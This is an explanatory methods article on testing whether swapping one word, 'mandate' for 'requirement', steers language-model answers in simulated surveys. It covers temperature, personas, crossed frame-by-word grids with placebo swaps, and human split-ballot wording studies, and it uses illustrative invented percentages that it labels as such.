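# Testing whether question wording steers language-model answers: "mandate", "requirement" and simulated opinion

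## What a wording test on a language model measures

A wording test on a language model checks whether changing one word in a question shifts the model's answers in a consistent direction. A language model is a program that continues text, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. The tester asks the model two versions of a question that differ only in the word being tested, then compares the answers. Survey researchers have long run the same kind of experiment on people, giving each half of a sample a different wording.

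The example throughout is the question "Do you support or oppose a vaccination mandate for hospital staff?" A second version replaces "mandate" with "requirement". Both words describe a rule that staff must follow, but "mandate" may carry a political charge that "requirement" lacks, and a model trained on human writing may have learned the difference. This is hard to test because a model's answers also change for reasons unrelated to the word.

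### The answer distribution and temperature

A language model can answer "Support" to the mandate question one time and "Oppose" the next, even when the wording is identical, because of how it produces text. *Out of One, Many* (2022), in which Lisa Argyle and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 to simulate survey samples, describes such a model as a conditional probability distribution. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A selection step picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Changing the earlier text changes the probabilities of what follows. A wording test changes a single word, which is the smallest useful change of this kind.

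A tester can learn very little from one answer. The tester needs the answer distribution, which is the share of each answer when the same prompt is sent to the model many times. If 100 calls return "Support" 60 times and "Oppose" 40 times, the estimated distribution is 60/40.

The spread of that distribution depends partly on temperature, which *Temperature*, a documentation page from the AI company Cohere, defines as a number for tuning the degree of randomness. The software divides the model's internal scores by this number before turning them into probabilities. For a one-word answer with two options, the odds at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. A 60/40 split at temperature 1 becomes about 69/31 at 0.5 and 55/45 at 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the more likely answer.

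The temperature setting also changes the size of the measured difference between wordings. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model returns "Support" 48% of the time under "mandate" and 53% under "requirement". At 0.5 the figures would be 46% and 56%, and at zero they would be 0% and 100%. The model and the two questions are the same in each case, so an effect size means little unless the tester also reports the temperature.

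Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still vary from run to run at temperature zero, even when the model always takes the likeliest token. Cohere's page, by contrast, promises identical output at that setting. Many recent models have no usable temperature setting. According to Nette's software documentation page *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on return an error if a temperature is set, while Gemini silently ignores it. Gemini's behaviour is more dangerous for a tester, who may keep adjusting a number that has no effect. With such models, testers can only accept the vendor's settings and measure the resulting distribution with repeats, which are further calls with exactly the same prompt.

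### Personas and simulated respondents

Most opinion work with language models adds a description of a person for the model to imitate. A short prompt of this kind could read:

> Answer as this person: woman, 52, lives in a small town in Ohio, works as a school secretary, votes Republican. Do you support or oppose a vaccination mandate for hospital staff? Reply with one word only, Support or Oppose.

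The description is the persona, and a model answering under it is a simulated respondent. Researchers often call a few hundred or a few thousand simulated respondents with different personas a silicon sample. The last sentence of the prompt imposes a forced choice, which means the model may answer only with one of the listed options.

Prompts in actual studies range from one line to a full page. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, gave each simulated shopper five attributes: age, gender, occupation, income and marital status. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used 31 attributes, all copied from the answers of a real participant in the European Social Survey. Of these, 21 were ratings of personal values such as following rules or seeking adventure. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers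 but Not the Respondents*, also showed the model a few of the respondent's earlier answers. They wrote three formats for the persona and three for the instruction and assigned them at random, so that no single phrasing could influence the whole sample.

The persona and the instructions are part of the prompt and can affect the model's answer, so a wording test has to keep them the same for both wordings or vary them in the same way.

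### Three reasons why two runs differ

If the same 48% and 53% were shares of a silicon sample, the five-point gap could come from random variation between repeats, from the variation that any rewording causes, or from a consistent effect of the word itself.

Random variation is the easiest to deal with, because making more calls reduces it. With 200 independent answers per wording, chance alone would typically move the gap by about five percentage points in either direction, compared with about half a point with 20,000 answers per wording.

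Simulated respondents often vary surprisingly little when the same persona is asked the same question again. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 20 opinion questions under each of five personas, repeating each combination 50 times at temperature 1. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same. Suchecki and Florès found that with GPT-5-mini, the variation between three runs of the same persona was only 12% of the variation among real people that the persona did not explain.

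Changing the prompt varies a model's answers more than raising the temperature does. Jang and colleagues measured this variation as entropy, which is zero when every answer is identical and about 0.69 when the answers split evenly between two options. Raising the temperature to 1.5 added 0.07, while varying the phrasing, the order of the options and the position of the persona added 0.42. The second figure combines three changes, so it does not isolate the effect of phrasing, but it suggests that testers should expect more trouble from the prompt than from the temperature.

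The problem is ordinary variation between rewordings. A robustness variant is a rewording meant to keep both the meaning and the tone of the original question. For the example, one such variant is "Are you for or against a vaccination mandate for hospital staff?" It should draw the same answers as the original, but often it doesn't.

Helm and Priebe showed how badly this can mislead. They had a language model write 50 versions of a customer's remark about wanting sneakers, such as "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers", and asked simulated shoppers whether they too would be interested. They then compared the answers to one half of the versions with the answers to the other half. Both halves described the same product, so any difference a test reported was a false alarm. Standard statistical tests, set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, raised one more than 80% of the time in some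 set-ups. This happened because a given phrasing tended to shift many personas in the same direction, so simulating more shoppers made false alarms more frequent instead of averaging the shift away.

A wording test measures the effect of a single word on a language model's answers. "Mandate" starts as a candidate term, a word the tester suspects of shifting answers. It becomes a steering term if it shifts them in the same direction across different frames, where a frame is the sentence around the word.

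Helm and Priebe's statistical model puts all of this on one line. They compared whole messages, sneakers against boots, but the structure carries over to a single word:

> log-odds of "Support" = persona's baseline + effect of the word + shift from the rewording, shared by all personas + shift particular to this persona and rewording

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "Support" and the probability of "Oppose". Each repeat of the question is a random draw between the two answers, with odds set by that ratio.

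On this scale, a word effect of 0.2 lifts a persona from 50% support to 55%, but lifts one at 99% only to 99.2%. A sample full of simulated respondents with nearly fixed answers can therefore hide a real effect. Something like this happened with two of the smaller models that Helm and Priebe tried, which answered "Yes" almost regardless of the question. Even a test built to cope with rewordings found a difference between sneakers and boots in at most 3% of runs.

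### Why one pair of questions is not enough

Suppose a tester writes seven versions of the mandate question and asks the same silicon sample each one, with enough model calls that chance has little effect on the results. The percentages here are invented.

| Version (all with "mandate") | Support |
|---|---|
| Do you support or oppose a vaccination mandate for hospital employees? | 44% |
| Would you support or oppose a vaccination mandate for people who work in hospitals? | 47% |
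| Do you support or oppose a vaccination mandate for hospital staff? | 48% |
| What is your position on a vaccination mandate for hospital staff, support or oppose? | 50% |
| Are you for or against a vaccination mandate for hospital staff? | 52% |
| A vaccination mandate for hospital staff: do you support it or oppose it? | 55% |
| Thinking of hospital staff, do you support or oppose a vaccination mandate for them? | 58% |

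The "requirement" version of the original question scored 53%, five points above the 48% in the third row. That score falls within the 44% to 58% range of the seven versions that keep the word "mandate". Of the 21 possible pairs of those seven versions, 12 differ by five points or more, so two picked at random would differ by at least as much as "mandate" and "requirement" more than half the time.

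Swapping "staff" for "employees" moved the total by almost as much as the "mandate" wording did, so more calls to the model would not show that "mandate" has a special effect. They would establish only that these two particular sentences draw different answers, which may well be true.

Making the same swap in all seven sentences would help. If "requirement" came out four to six points ahead in every one, ordinary variation would be a poor explanation, because it would have had to favour the same word seven times in a row. If "requirement" gained in four sentences and lost in three, the original five points were probably noise from the phrasing. The designs that follow are based on crossing words with sentences in this way.

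### Who runs these tests, and whose view they measure

Researchers who simulate surveys are the most obvious users of a wording test. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes silicon samples as already widely used in psychology, economics, sociology and marketing. According to Kumagae and Kaneko, researchers typically use them to estimate the distribution of opinions, gauge groups that are hard to recruit, and try out a questionnaire before giving it to real people. Pollsters also have a commercial interest in simulation. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, from the survey firm Verasight, estimates that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete a pollster's interview, and reports that Gallup has begun researching simulated respondents. For all of these users, if a term steers the model's answers, a result that seems to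 describe the public may only reflect the wording of the questionnaire. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) therefore treats stability under changes of prompt as a basic condition of validity.

Firms that test messages have a different interest, because they are choosing which wording to use. A hospital deciding whether to announce a "mandate" or a "requirement" wants to know which word meets less resistance. Political campaigns face the same choice, and Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, describes the prospect of campaigns testing material on focus groups of simulated voters. The risk is choosing a slogan because of a gap that another paraphrase would have reversed. The choice of model can also reverse the gap. In Helm and Priebe's comparison, two models of about the same size, one from Mistral and one from Qwen, gave different answers on whether shoppers preferred sneakers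 or boots.

Finally, evaluators want to know what values a model expresses when nobody has told it whom to imitate. *Opportunities and risks of LLMs in survey research* (Rothschild, Brand and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Hartmann and colleagues that found a left-libertarian lean in an early version of ChatGPT, and work by Röttger and colleagues that found models' political answers changed between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of the options, and that correcting for this moves the answers closer to an even spread. An evaluator who reports that a model opposes vaccination mandates needs to know whether it would also oppose vaccination requirements.

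The evaluator is asking for the model's own view, meaning only its tendency to answer one way when the prompt contains no persona. Survey researchers and firms mostly ask for a simulated view. The same percentage means different things in the two cases. With no persona, 48% support means that the model answered "Support" in 48 of 100 repeats. With 1,000 personas and one call each, it means that 480 personas answered "Support", and most of them might do so again on every repeat.

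If replacing "mandate" with "requirement" changes the answers a model gives without personas, the wording shifts the model's default answer. With personas, a change means that some simulated people switched sides, perhaps because the model has learned how Republicans in Ohio talk about mandates, or because the word affects the model whoever it is imitating. Running the test with and without personas gives some indication of which explanation is right. Neither result shows that real people would react the same way, and Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, written for the Pew Research Center, that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly.

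A tester can also skip the role-play and ask the model to forecast what percentage of the public would choose each answer. This can give a very different result from the same model. On 100 questions from Pew surveys, Jang and colleagues measured how far such forecasts and the pooled answers of 100 personas were from the human results, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The forecasts scored 0.22 and the personas 0.46.

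## Choosing the words to test, and how people react to them

A tester should choose a short list of words, with a reason for including each one, and before running the first query, write down which way they expect each word to shift the model's answers. If they tried every synonym in a thesaurus and reported the ones that shifted the answers, some of those would have done so by chance.

The best reason to choose a pair of words is evidence from a split-ballot experiment, in which survey researchers randomly give each person one of two wordings of a question. The two halves of the sample should hold much the same opinions, so a difference in their answers too large to be sampling error must come from the wording.

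### "Allow" and "forbid"

Donald Rugg reported an early experiment on question wording in 1941. Some people were asked whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, so the choice of verb changed the result by 21 percentage points.

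Many researchers have repeated the experiment, including Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in 1981, and others have since tested the same two verbs on language models. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, conclude from the human studies that the size and even the direction of the effect vary from question to question. They cite Holleman's meta-analysis of earlier experiments, which found a large average effect but enough variation that some new experiments would show the opposite effect.

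The gap between "forbid" and "allow" questions seems to depend on people without a firm view. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, ran four experiments with 1,008 German adults and traced the gap to indifferent respondents, who answer "no" to both questions because they would neither forbid a thing nor allow it. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, likewise found that people hold similar attitudes whichever verb is used, but that the verb affects how they translate those attitudes into answers.

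A drawback of testing a model with "allow" and "forbid" is that a "yes" to one question means the same as a "no" to the other, so a tendency to answer "no" would produce a gap between the two versions. "Mandate" and "requirement" avoid this because "Support" means support for the rule in both versions.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

A much larger wording effect appears in the General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC runs in the United States. Its interviewers name areas of government spending and ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each. Since 1984, part of the sample has heard different names for 11 of the areas. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, pooled 15 surveys with about 29,300 respondents. In the table, a positive gap means more people answered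 "too little" under the standard wording.

| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Average gap in "too little" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
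| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

"Welfare" drew less support than "assistance to the poor" in all 15 surveys, by 38 to 47 points. The gap has lasted. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) reports 24% for "welfare" and 63% for "assistance to the poor" in 1984, and 24% and 73% in 2018.

The last two rows show how much answers can differ between wordings that have no reliable effect over the whole period. Nobody would expect the word "program" to change opinions about space, so that pair works as a placebo swap, an exchange of words with no expected effect. In single years, the space pair still differed by up to 1.9 points and the defence pair by up to 4.4. A tester with only one year's figures might have mistaken the 4.4-point gap for an effect of the wording.

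Intuition is a poor guide to which words to test. On average, answers about "foreign aid" differed from answers about "assistance to other countries" by less than a point, though "foreign aid" seems a natural candidate because Americans have long wanted to cut it. *When a Label Doesn't Stick* describes an experiment in which adding the term "school voucher" to a description of the policy barely changed support, with differences within the margin of error.

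The rows for cities and crime are weak for a different reason, because changing the wording also changes the content of the question. "Solving" a problem implies success, which "assistance" does not, and "the rising crime rate" includes the claim that crime is rising. People can reasonably answer such questions differently. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" aren't exact synonyms either, but they come closer to naming the same spending.

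### A reason for the direction

A known gap between people's answers to two wordings is enough to predict a direction, but explaining the gap makes further predictions possible. In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), Smith looked for an explanation by comparing people's answers about spending with their other opinions.

Racial attitudes correlated about equally with answers about "welfare" and answers about "the poor". This counts against the theory that "welfare" was a code word for race, which predicts a stronger correlation for "welfare". Attitudes to taxes did differ between the two wordings. In 1984, people who opposed more spending on welfare were more likely to call their own taxes too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly less likely to. Smith inferred that "welfare" makes people think of waste and cost. The evidence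 is only correlational, and the tax link nearly disappeared in 1985, though it was significant in four of the six surveys Smith checked.

The same reasoning applies to vaccination. If the word "mandate" lowers support because it makes people think of coercion, it should lower support more among people who distrust government, and a tester can write personas to check this.

Wording effects can also shrink over time. "Halting the rising crime rate" beat "law enforcement" by 12.8 points in 1984 but by only 4.6 in 2004. Smith's 2006 report suggests that people may have noticed crime falling, or that "law enforcement" may have gained a warmer tone. A wording effect measured on people should therefore be reported with its year, and it isn't obvious which year's public a model trained on decades of text should resemble.

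### What "mandate" and "requirement" mean

A mandate is an order from an authority, which suggests compulsion. Winning candidates also claim a mandate, meaning that voters have authorised their programme. A requirement is more often a condition for getting or keeping something, such as a job, a school place or a seat on a plane, and people can refuse to meet it if they are willing to go without that thing.

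The electoral sense of "mandate" is easy to exclude. In "a vaccination mandate for hospital staff", the word can only mean a rule. The test can't use "Does the governor have a mandate to vaccinate hospital staff?", because "mandate" could have its electoral sense there and "requirement" would make no sense in its place.

The difference between an order and a condition is a bigger problem, because it may be a difference in policy. In May 2021 the COVID States Project's *Public support for vaccine requirements* reported 62% support for requiring everyone to get a COVID-19 vaccine, 67% for requiring vaccination for air travel and 65% for requiring it to return to university. If some readers take "mandate" as a general order and "requirement" as a condition of employment, part of any gap comes from the rule they have in mind and not from the tone of the word. The tester can reduce this problem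 by stating the same consequence in both versions, for instance that staff who refuse will lose their jobs.

Pollsters and researchers often ignore the distinction between "mandate" and "requirement". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Vaccine Mandate vs. Parental Choice* (2025) has "mandate" in its title, but its respondents read that children should be "required" to be vaccinated to attend public school. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (Albarracin, Jung and colleagues, 2021) uses the two words as synonyms.

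*Estimating the size of "anti-vax" and vaccine hesitant populations* combines items worded with "mandatory", "requiring" and "requirement" into one seven-item scale of support for mandates. The scale's reliability in the United States was 0.95 out of a possible 1, which means that people who supported one item tended to support the rest. This doesn't make the words equivalent, because the reliability would stay about as high if "mandatory" lowered everybody's support by the same amount.

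### Which side used which word

Main Street One's *The First Rule Of Talking About Vaccine Mandates* gives the most direct evidence on partisan usage. The communications advisory firm examined more than 2.35 million online messages around August 2021, when New York City and California were announcing vaccination rules. Opponents accounted for nearly all uses of vaccine "passport", and supporters for most uses of "require" and related words. The two sides used "mandate" and related words such as "mandatory" almost equally.

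Main Street One advised its readers to avoid "mandate", saying that "requirements" draws the most support. The data don't support that advice, because the words weren't assigned at random, as they would be in a split-ballot experiment. The data show who chose each word, and people who already favoured vaccination rules may have preferred the milder one.

Usage may matter more for language models than for people, though. A model learns from text which words tend to appear near which opinions, so a word that supporters favour could raise the probability of "Support" even if it doesn't persuade people. On that reasoning, "requirement" should produce more support than "mandate", and "passport" should produce the least. The even split for "mandate" is a reason to expect only a modest gap between it and "requirement". A vaccine passport is a document that proves vaccination, so using "passport"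 would change the policy as well as the tone.

### An experiment that held the word constant

On 3–5 October 2021, The Economist/YouGov (2021) polled 1,500 US adult citizens, randomly giving each half a different version of a question about "Mandates at some workplaces requiring workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19". One half read that these had led to "some workers getting vaccinated", and the other half read that they had led to workers "losing their jobs because they refuse to get vaccinated". Everyone then said whether they agreed or disagreed with the mandates. Because both versions used the word "mandates", the poll can't show how the word itself affected people's answers.

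| Stated consequence | Respondents | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers getting vaccinated | 752 | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Workers losing their jobs | 747 | 48% | 43% | 10% |

Agreement fell from 83% to 81% among Democrats and from 26% to 24% among Republicans. It stayed at 45% among independents.

YouGov's (2021) experiment did not test replacing "mandate" with "requirement". Both halves of the sample read "mandates" and "requiring", and only the stated consequence differed. YouGov's conclusion that people held firm views of vaccine mandates "no matter how they're described" is therefore broader than the experiment supports.

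Even on the consequence, the result doesn't rule out an effect. With about 750 people in each half, chance alone typically moves the gap by 2.6 points, and weighting the sample makes that somewhat larger. A poll of this size would miss a true five-point effect about half the time.

The answers suggest why any wording effect might be small. About two-thirds of each half agreed or disagreed strongly, so only about a third lacked a firm view. If Hippler and Schwarz's account of "forbid" applies here, most of any shift in answers would have to come from that third.

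### No direct test on people

No published split-ballot experiment appears to swap "mandate" for "requirement" and keep the rest of the question the same. The nearest studies vary the argument for the policy or the policy itself. Viskupič and Wiltse (2023), in *Message framing, partisanship, and popular support for COVID-19 vaccine mandate*, surveyed 1,199 people in May 2022 and varied whether the text stressed a mandate's benefits to society or to the economy. Albarracin and colleagues compared requiring vaccination with leaving people free to choose, and found that requirements strengthened the intention to get vaccinated.

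Without such an experiment, nobody can say whether the word changes people's answers, in which direction or by how much. A tester can still measure how the word affects a model's answers. But if the model's answers show five points more support for a "requirement" than for a "mandate", the tester has no human result to compare them with, and can't tell whether people would react the same way, less strongly or not at all.

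*Things that make ya go…hmmm…*, by the consultancy Olson Zaltman, compares two YouGov polls. In one, 37% agreed that schools should be "allowed to mandate" vaccines for their students. In the other, 71% agreed that parents should be "required" to vaccinate their children against measles, mumps and rubella. YouGov's *Do you think parents should be required to have their children vaccinated* (2022) confirms the second figure, from 5,069 adults on 17 February 2022. Olson Zaltman concludes that most people reject vaccines that are "mandated" but accept vaccines that are "required", although the two questions differ in other ways too.

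But the two questions also differ in who acts, schools or parents, and in whether they name a disease. When the parents' question named COVID-19 instead of measles, mumps and rubella, agreement dropped from 71% to 48%, even though both versions used "required". That 23-point drop leaves 11 of the original 34 points, which the difference between schools and parents could explain.

A comparison of two polls from 2021 has similar problems. In May, the COVID States Project found 62% support for "requiring" everyone to be vaccinated. In September, AP-NORC (2021) found that half of Americans approved of the Biden administration's plan to "mandate" vaccination or regular testing for most workers. Support was again lower with "mandate", this time by 12 points, but the polls covered different policies, and the second measured approval of a particular administration's plan.

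Opinion also changed between polls. In Gallup's surveys, the share of US workers who strongly favoured vaccination requirements rose from 29% in May to 45% later. KFF, a health research organisation, found that support for the federal government requiring employers to mandate vaccines had fallen five points since October. Agreement with the Annenberg Public Policy Center's statement about required school vaccination rose from 63% in August 2023 to 70% in April 2025, though the wording stayed the same.

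Polls can disagree this much even when they use the same key word and are published close together. Annenberg's 70% dates from April 2025. Two months later, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Amid multi-state measles outbreak, 79% of Americans support routine childhood vaccine requirements* (2025) reported 79%. Both polls were about vaccination for school and used "required". But Annenberg's respondents chose between a requirement and a statement in favour of parental choice, and 13% were not sure. If two "required" polls can differ by nine points, a gap of 11 or 12 between a "mandate" poll and a "required" poll is weak evidence about the effect of the word.

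### Writing the prediction down

In the running example, the words' meanings, their online usage and flawed comparisons between polls all suggest that "requirement" is the more favourable word. This evidence is thin, so it supports a prediction but not a conclusion.

Writing down the expected direction beforehand matters because a tester could easily explain either result afterwards. If "mandate" drew more support, for example, the tester could argue that the word sounds official and lawful. Suppose the tester calls a word a steering term when it shifts support the same way in at least six of seven frames. A word with no effect, equally likely to gain or lose support in each frame, would pass that test one time in eight, or one time in 16 if the shift also had to match a direction named beforehand.

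A longer list also makes it more likely that a word will pass by chance. If ten words have no effect and the tester predicts no directions, the chance that at least one passes is 74%. Predicting a direction for each word lowers it to 48%, which is still far too high. Requiring the predicted direction in all seven frames lowers it to about 8% but misses more weak effects. These figures assume that the words and frames behave independently, which may not be true in practice. Under any rule, the tester should report every word on the list, including those that showed no effect.

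For the hospital question, the note could read:

> "Requirement" will draw a larger share of "Support" than "mandate" in all seven frames. The gap will be larger for personas with moderate politics than for strong partisans. Swapping "staff" for "employees" will produce no consistent gap. If "mandate" draws the larger share, the prediction has failed, and the reversed effect is a new hypothesis to test on new frames.

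## Writing variants that separate a loaded word from ordinary rephrasing

To test the written prediction that "requirement" will draw more support than "mandate", it is best to try every candidate term in the same set of sentences. The tester writes eight or more frames, which are differently worded versions of the hospital question with a blank for the term. Every term goes into every frame, and the answer options stay the same. Two questions from one frame form a minimal pair because they differ only in the tested word. Questions that use the same term in different frames are robustness variants, and comparing their answers shows how much ordinary rewording changes the result.

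### Building the grid

Each frame is a sentence with a blank. A short program should fill the blank, because a person or a language model retyping the sentence could easily change a second word without anyone noticing. Every word on the list must fit the blank grammatically. In "Should hospitals ___ vaccination for their staff?", "mandate" fits but "requirement" does not, and using "require" instead would test a different pair of words.

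Some of the seven versions written earlier for the mandate question can't serve as frames. Every question ends with the same instruction to reply with either "Support" or "Oppose", but "Are you for or against" invites the answers "for" and "against". The versions with "hospital employees" and "people who work in hospitals" replace a noun that the other frames keep.

Yes/no questions don't belong in the grid either. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that the models they tested leaned towards "yes" whether "yes" meant supporting or opposing the topic. That tendency could push the scores for both words close to 100%, making a real effect hard to see.

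The grid below gives invented percentages for eight frames, each written in three versions. The third version keeps "mandate" but replaces "staff" with "employees" as a placebo swap. The "mandate" scores in the first four rows come from the earlier example.

| | Frame | "Mandate" | "Requirement" | Word gap | "Mandate" with "employees" | Placebo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do you support or oppose a vaccination ___ for hospital staff? | 48% | 53% | +5 | 44% | −4 |
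| 2 | What is your position on a vaccination ___ for hospital staff, support or oppose? | 50% | 52% | +2 | 51% | +1 |
| 3 | A vaccination ___ for hospital staff: do you support it or oppose it? | 55% | 61% | +6 | 59% | +4 |
| 4 | Thinking of hospital staff, do you support or oppose a vaccination ___ for them? | 58% | 62% | +4 | 57% | −1 |
| 5 | Would you say you support or oppose a vaccination ___ for hospital staff? | 46% | 52% | +6 | 49% | +3 |
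| 6 | Some people support a vaccination ___ for hospital staff and others oppose it. Do you support or oppose it? | 51% | 50% | −1 | 48% | −3 |
| 7 | How do you feel about a vaccination ___ for hospital staff: do you support or oppose it? | 53% | 58% | +5 | 54% | +1 |
| 8 | Please say whether you support or oppose a vaccination ___ for hospital staff. | 49% | 54% | +5 | 52% | +3 |
| | Average | 51.25% | 55.25% | +4.0 | 51.75% | +0.5 |

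The "mandate" scores range from 46% to 58%, a 12-point spread caused by rewording alone. The average word gap is only a third of that, but the two scores in each row share a frame, so subtracting one from the other removes any effect the frame has on both. In the log-odds equation given earlier, the persona's baseline and both rewording shifts cancel, leaving the word's effect and some random variation. The gap is reversed in row 6, perhaps by chance or perhaps because mentioning both camps weakens the word's effect in that sentence.

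"Requirement" gains in seven frames and loses in one, while "employees" gains in five and loses in three, with an average gap close to zero. You couldn't see this difference from row 1 alone, where the gaps are five and four points.

A test that allows one exception needs at least eight frames to keep false alarms below 5%. A word with no effect would move the answers in the predicted direction in at least seven of eight frames about 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.25% for at least six of seven. Allowing two exceptions takes at least eleven frames. For the same number of queries, adding frames is also better than adding repeats. Helm and Priebe compared 20 phrasings asked five times each with five phrasings asked 20 times each, and for nearly every model they detected a real difference more often with 20 phrasings.

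If a survey asks the same person both versions of a question in a minimal pair, the first affects the answer to the second, so researchers have to split their samples. A tester using a language model can ask each question in a fresh conversation, where the model has no record of the previous one. Every simulated respondent can therefore answer all 24 questions in the grid, which takes 12,000 calls for 500 personas.

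### Choosing the placebo swap

The placebo swap should resemble the tested swap, except that its words aren't suspected of being loaded. "Staff" and "employees" are both ordinary nouns, as "mandate" and "requirement" are, and swapping them changes one word in the same sentence. A placebo that rewrote half the sentence would produce a larger difference in the answers and make almost any tested word look harmless by comparison.

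"Staff" and "employees" are not perfect synonyms. "Staff" can include agency nurses and self-employed doctors whom the hospital does not employ, so some simulated respondents could reasonably answer the two versions differently. A single placebo swap might also produce a small gap by chance. Three or four swaps, such as "position" and "view" in row 2, give a better idea of the usual range. If "employees" scored higher than "staff" in all eight frames, the tester should report an unexpected word effect rather than look for another placebo that shows no gap.

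A third term can help explain a gap. When "requirement" scores four points higher than "mandate", those two words alone can't show whether "mandate" lowers support or "requirement" raises it. If "rule" scored 55% in the same frames, the most likely explanation would be that "mandate" lowers support, although "rule" has its own associations and isn't a truly neutral baseline.

### Why a mixed list of paraphrases fails

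Comparing "mandate" and "requirement" can mislead if the two words appear in different paraphrases. This could happen if, to save work, you asked a language model for eight paraphrases of the question, some with each word, and compared the two groups. Suppose the paraphrases used "requirement" in frames 1, 2, 5 and 6 of the invented grid and "mandate" in frames 3, 4, 7 and 8. "Requirement" would average 51.75% and "mandate" 53.75%, a two-point lead for "mandate", even though "requirement" scored higher in seven of the eight frames.

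There are 70 ways to give "requirement" four of the eight frames and "mandate" the other four. Depending on the choice, the same scores produce a gap between −2 and +10 points. Five of the 70 choices reverse the direction, and five others more than double the true average gap of four points. The crossed grid removes these errors with eight frames. Assigning words to frames at random over a very long list would shrink them, but a list from a language model is not random, since the model may use "mandate" more in some kinds of sentence and "requirement" more in others.

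Published paraphrase sets contain this problem. To test whether models answer questions about values consistently, Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write paraphrases. They asked for questions that kept the same meaning and did not bias the answer, but did not specify any words to keep unchanged. One set, about transgender health coverage, includes both "Is it necessary for healthcare systems to mandate coverage for transgender-specific medical care?" and "Should coverage for transgender-specific medical care be a requirement for healthcare systems?"

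The two questions differ in at least four ways besides the choice between "mandate" and "requirement", so they are not quite the comparison that the hospital example needs.

| | "Mandate" question | "Requirement" question |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Is it necessary" | "Should" |
| Part of speech | Verb | Noun |
| Who makes the rule | Healthcare systems | Not stated |
| Who has to follow it | Not stated | Healthcare systems |

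The last two rows matter most. In the "mandate" question, healthcare systems impose coverage on somebody else, perhaps the insurers or clinics they work with, while in the "requirement" question somebody else, presumably a government, imposes it on them. A person who wants hospitals to set their own rules could answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The openings also differ in meaning, because people can think something should happen without thinking it necessary.

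The set was among those that models answered most consistently, but "mandate" could still have an effect, since a shift it caused could have cancelled one caused by "necessary". Moore and colleagues were not testing the word. A usable pair for a wording test would change only the noun in the second question, asking whether coverage should be "a requirement" or "a mandate" for healthcare systems.

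Helm and Priebe's rewordings of the remark about sneakers also mix several changes. The version with "trainers" also changes "buy" to "purchase", adds "new" and drops "a pair of". That is fine for averaging over many phrasings of a message, but not for testing the word "trainers". Helm and Priebe leave the surveyor to decide which rewordings count as equivalent. For a wording test, the first rule should be to keep the tested word and its neighbours unchanged.

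Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, argue more generally for making one kind of change at a time. They had two language models write five types of paraphrase: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, and African American English. The instructions ruled out other edits; those for prepositions, for example, barred replacing any other words with synonyms. When answers change after such a paraphrase, the auditor knows which kind of change caused the difference, whereas free rewording mixes all of them. A tester who asks a language model for frames should likewise tell it to leave the blank and the words "vaccination" and "hospital staff" unchanged.

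### Separating tone from content

The grid can show that "requirement" draws more support than "mandate", but not why. "Mandate" may simply sound harsher, or the model may take it to mean a stricter rule, as some human readers do.

To find out, the tester adds a second condition that spells out the rule, its penalty and its exemptions. The same text appears before every question, apart from the tested word:

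> Under the vaccination [mandate / requirement], hospital staff must be vaccinated against flu by 1 November each year. Staff with a medical reason not to be vaccinated are exempt. Anyone else who has not been vaccinated by that date will lose their job.

The eight frames then follow as before. The text uses "must" because "required" would put a form of "requirement", one of the candidate terms, into both versions. It also avoids words such as "refuse" and "fired", which could add their own tone.

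In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) alter the prompt to test whether a language model's recommendation deserves trust. Some alterations preserve the decision, such as reordering the options or substituting an equivalent phrase. If the recommendation changes under one of these, it has no support. Other alterations refine the context by making it more specific, and the recommendation may reasonably change because the new details can matter.

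By this standard, the eight frames are meant to preserve the decision and the spelled-out rule refines it. Overall support may therefore rise or fall when the tester adds the details, and neither result counts against the model. What matters is whether the gap between the words changes. These invented averages over the eight frames show one possible outcome:

| Text before the question | "Mandate" | "Requirement" | Gap |
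|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 55% | +4 |
| Rule, penalty and exemptions | 44% | 45% | +1 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 52% | 56% | +4 |

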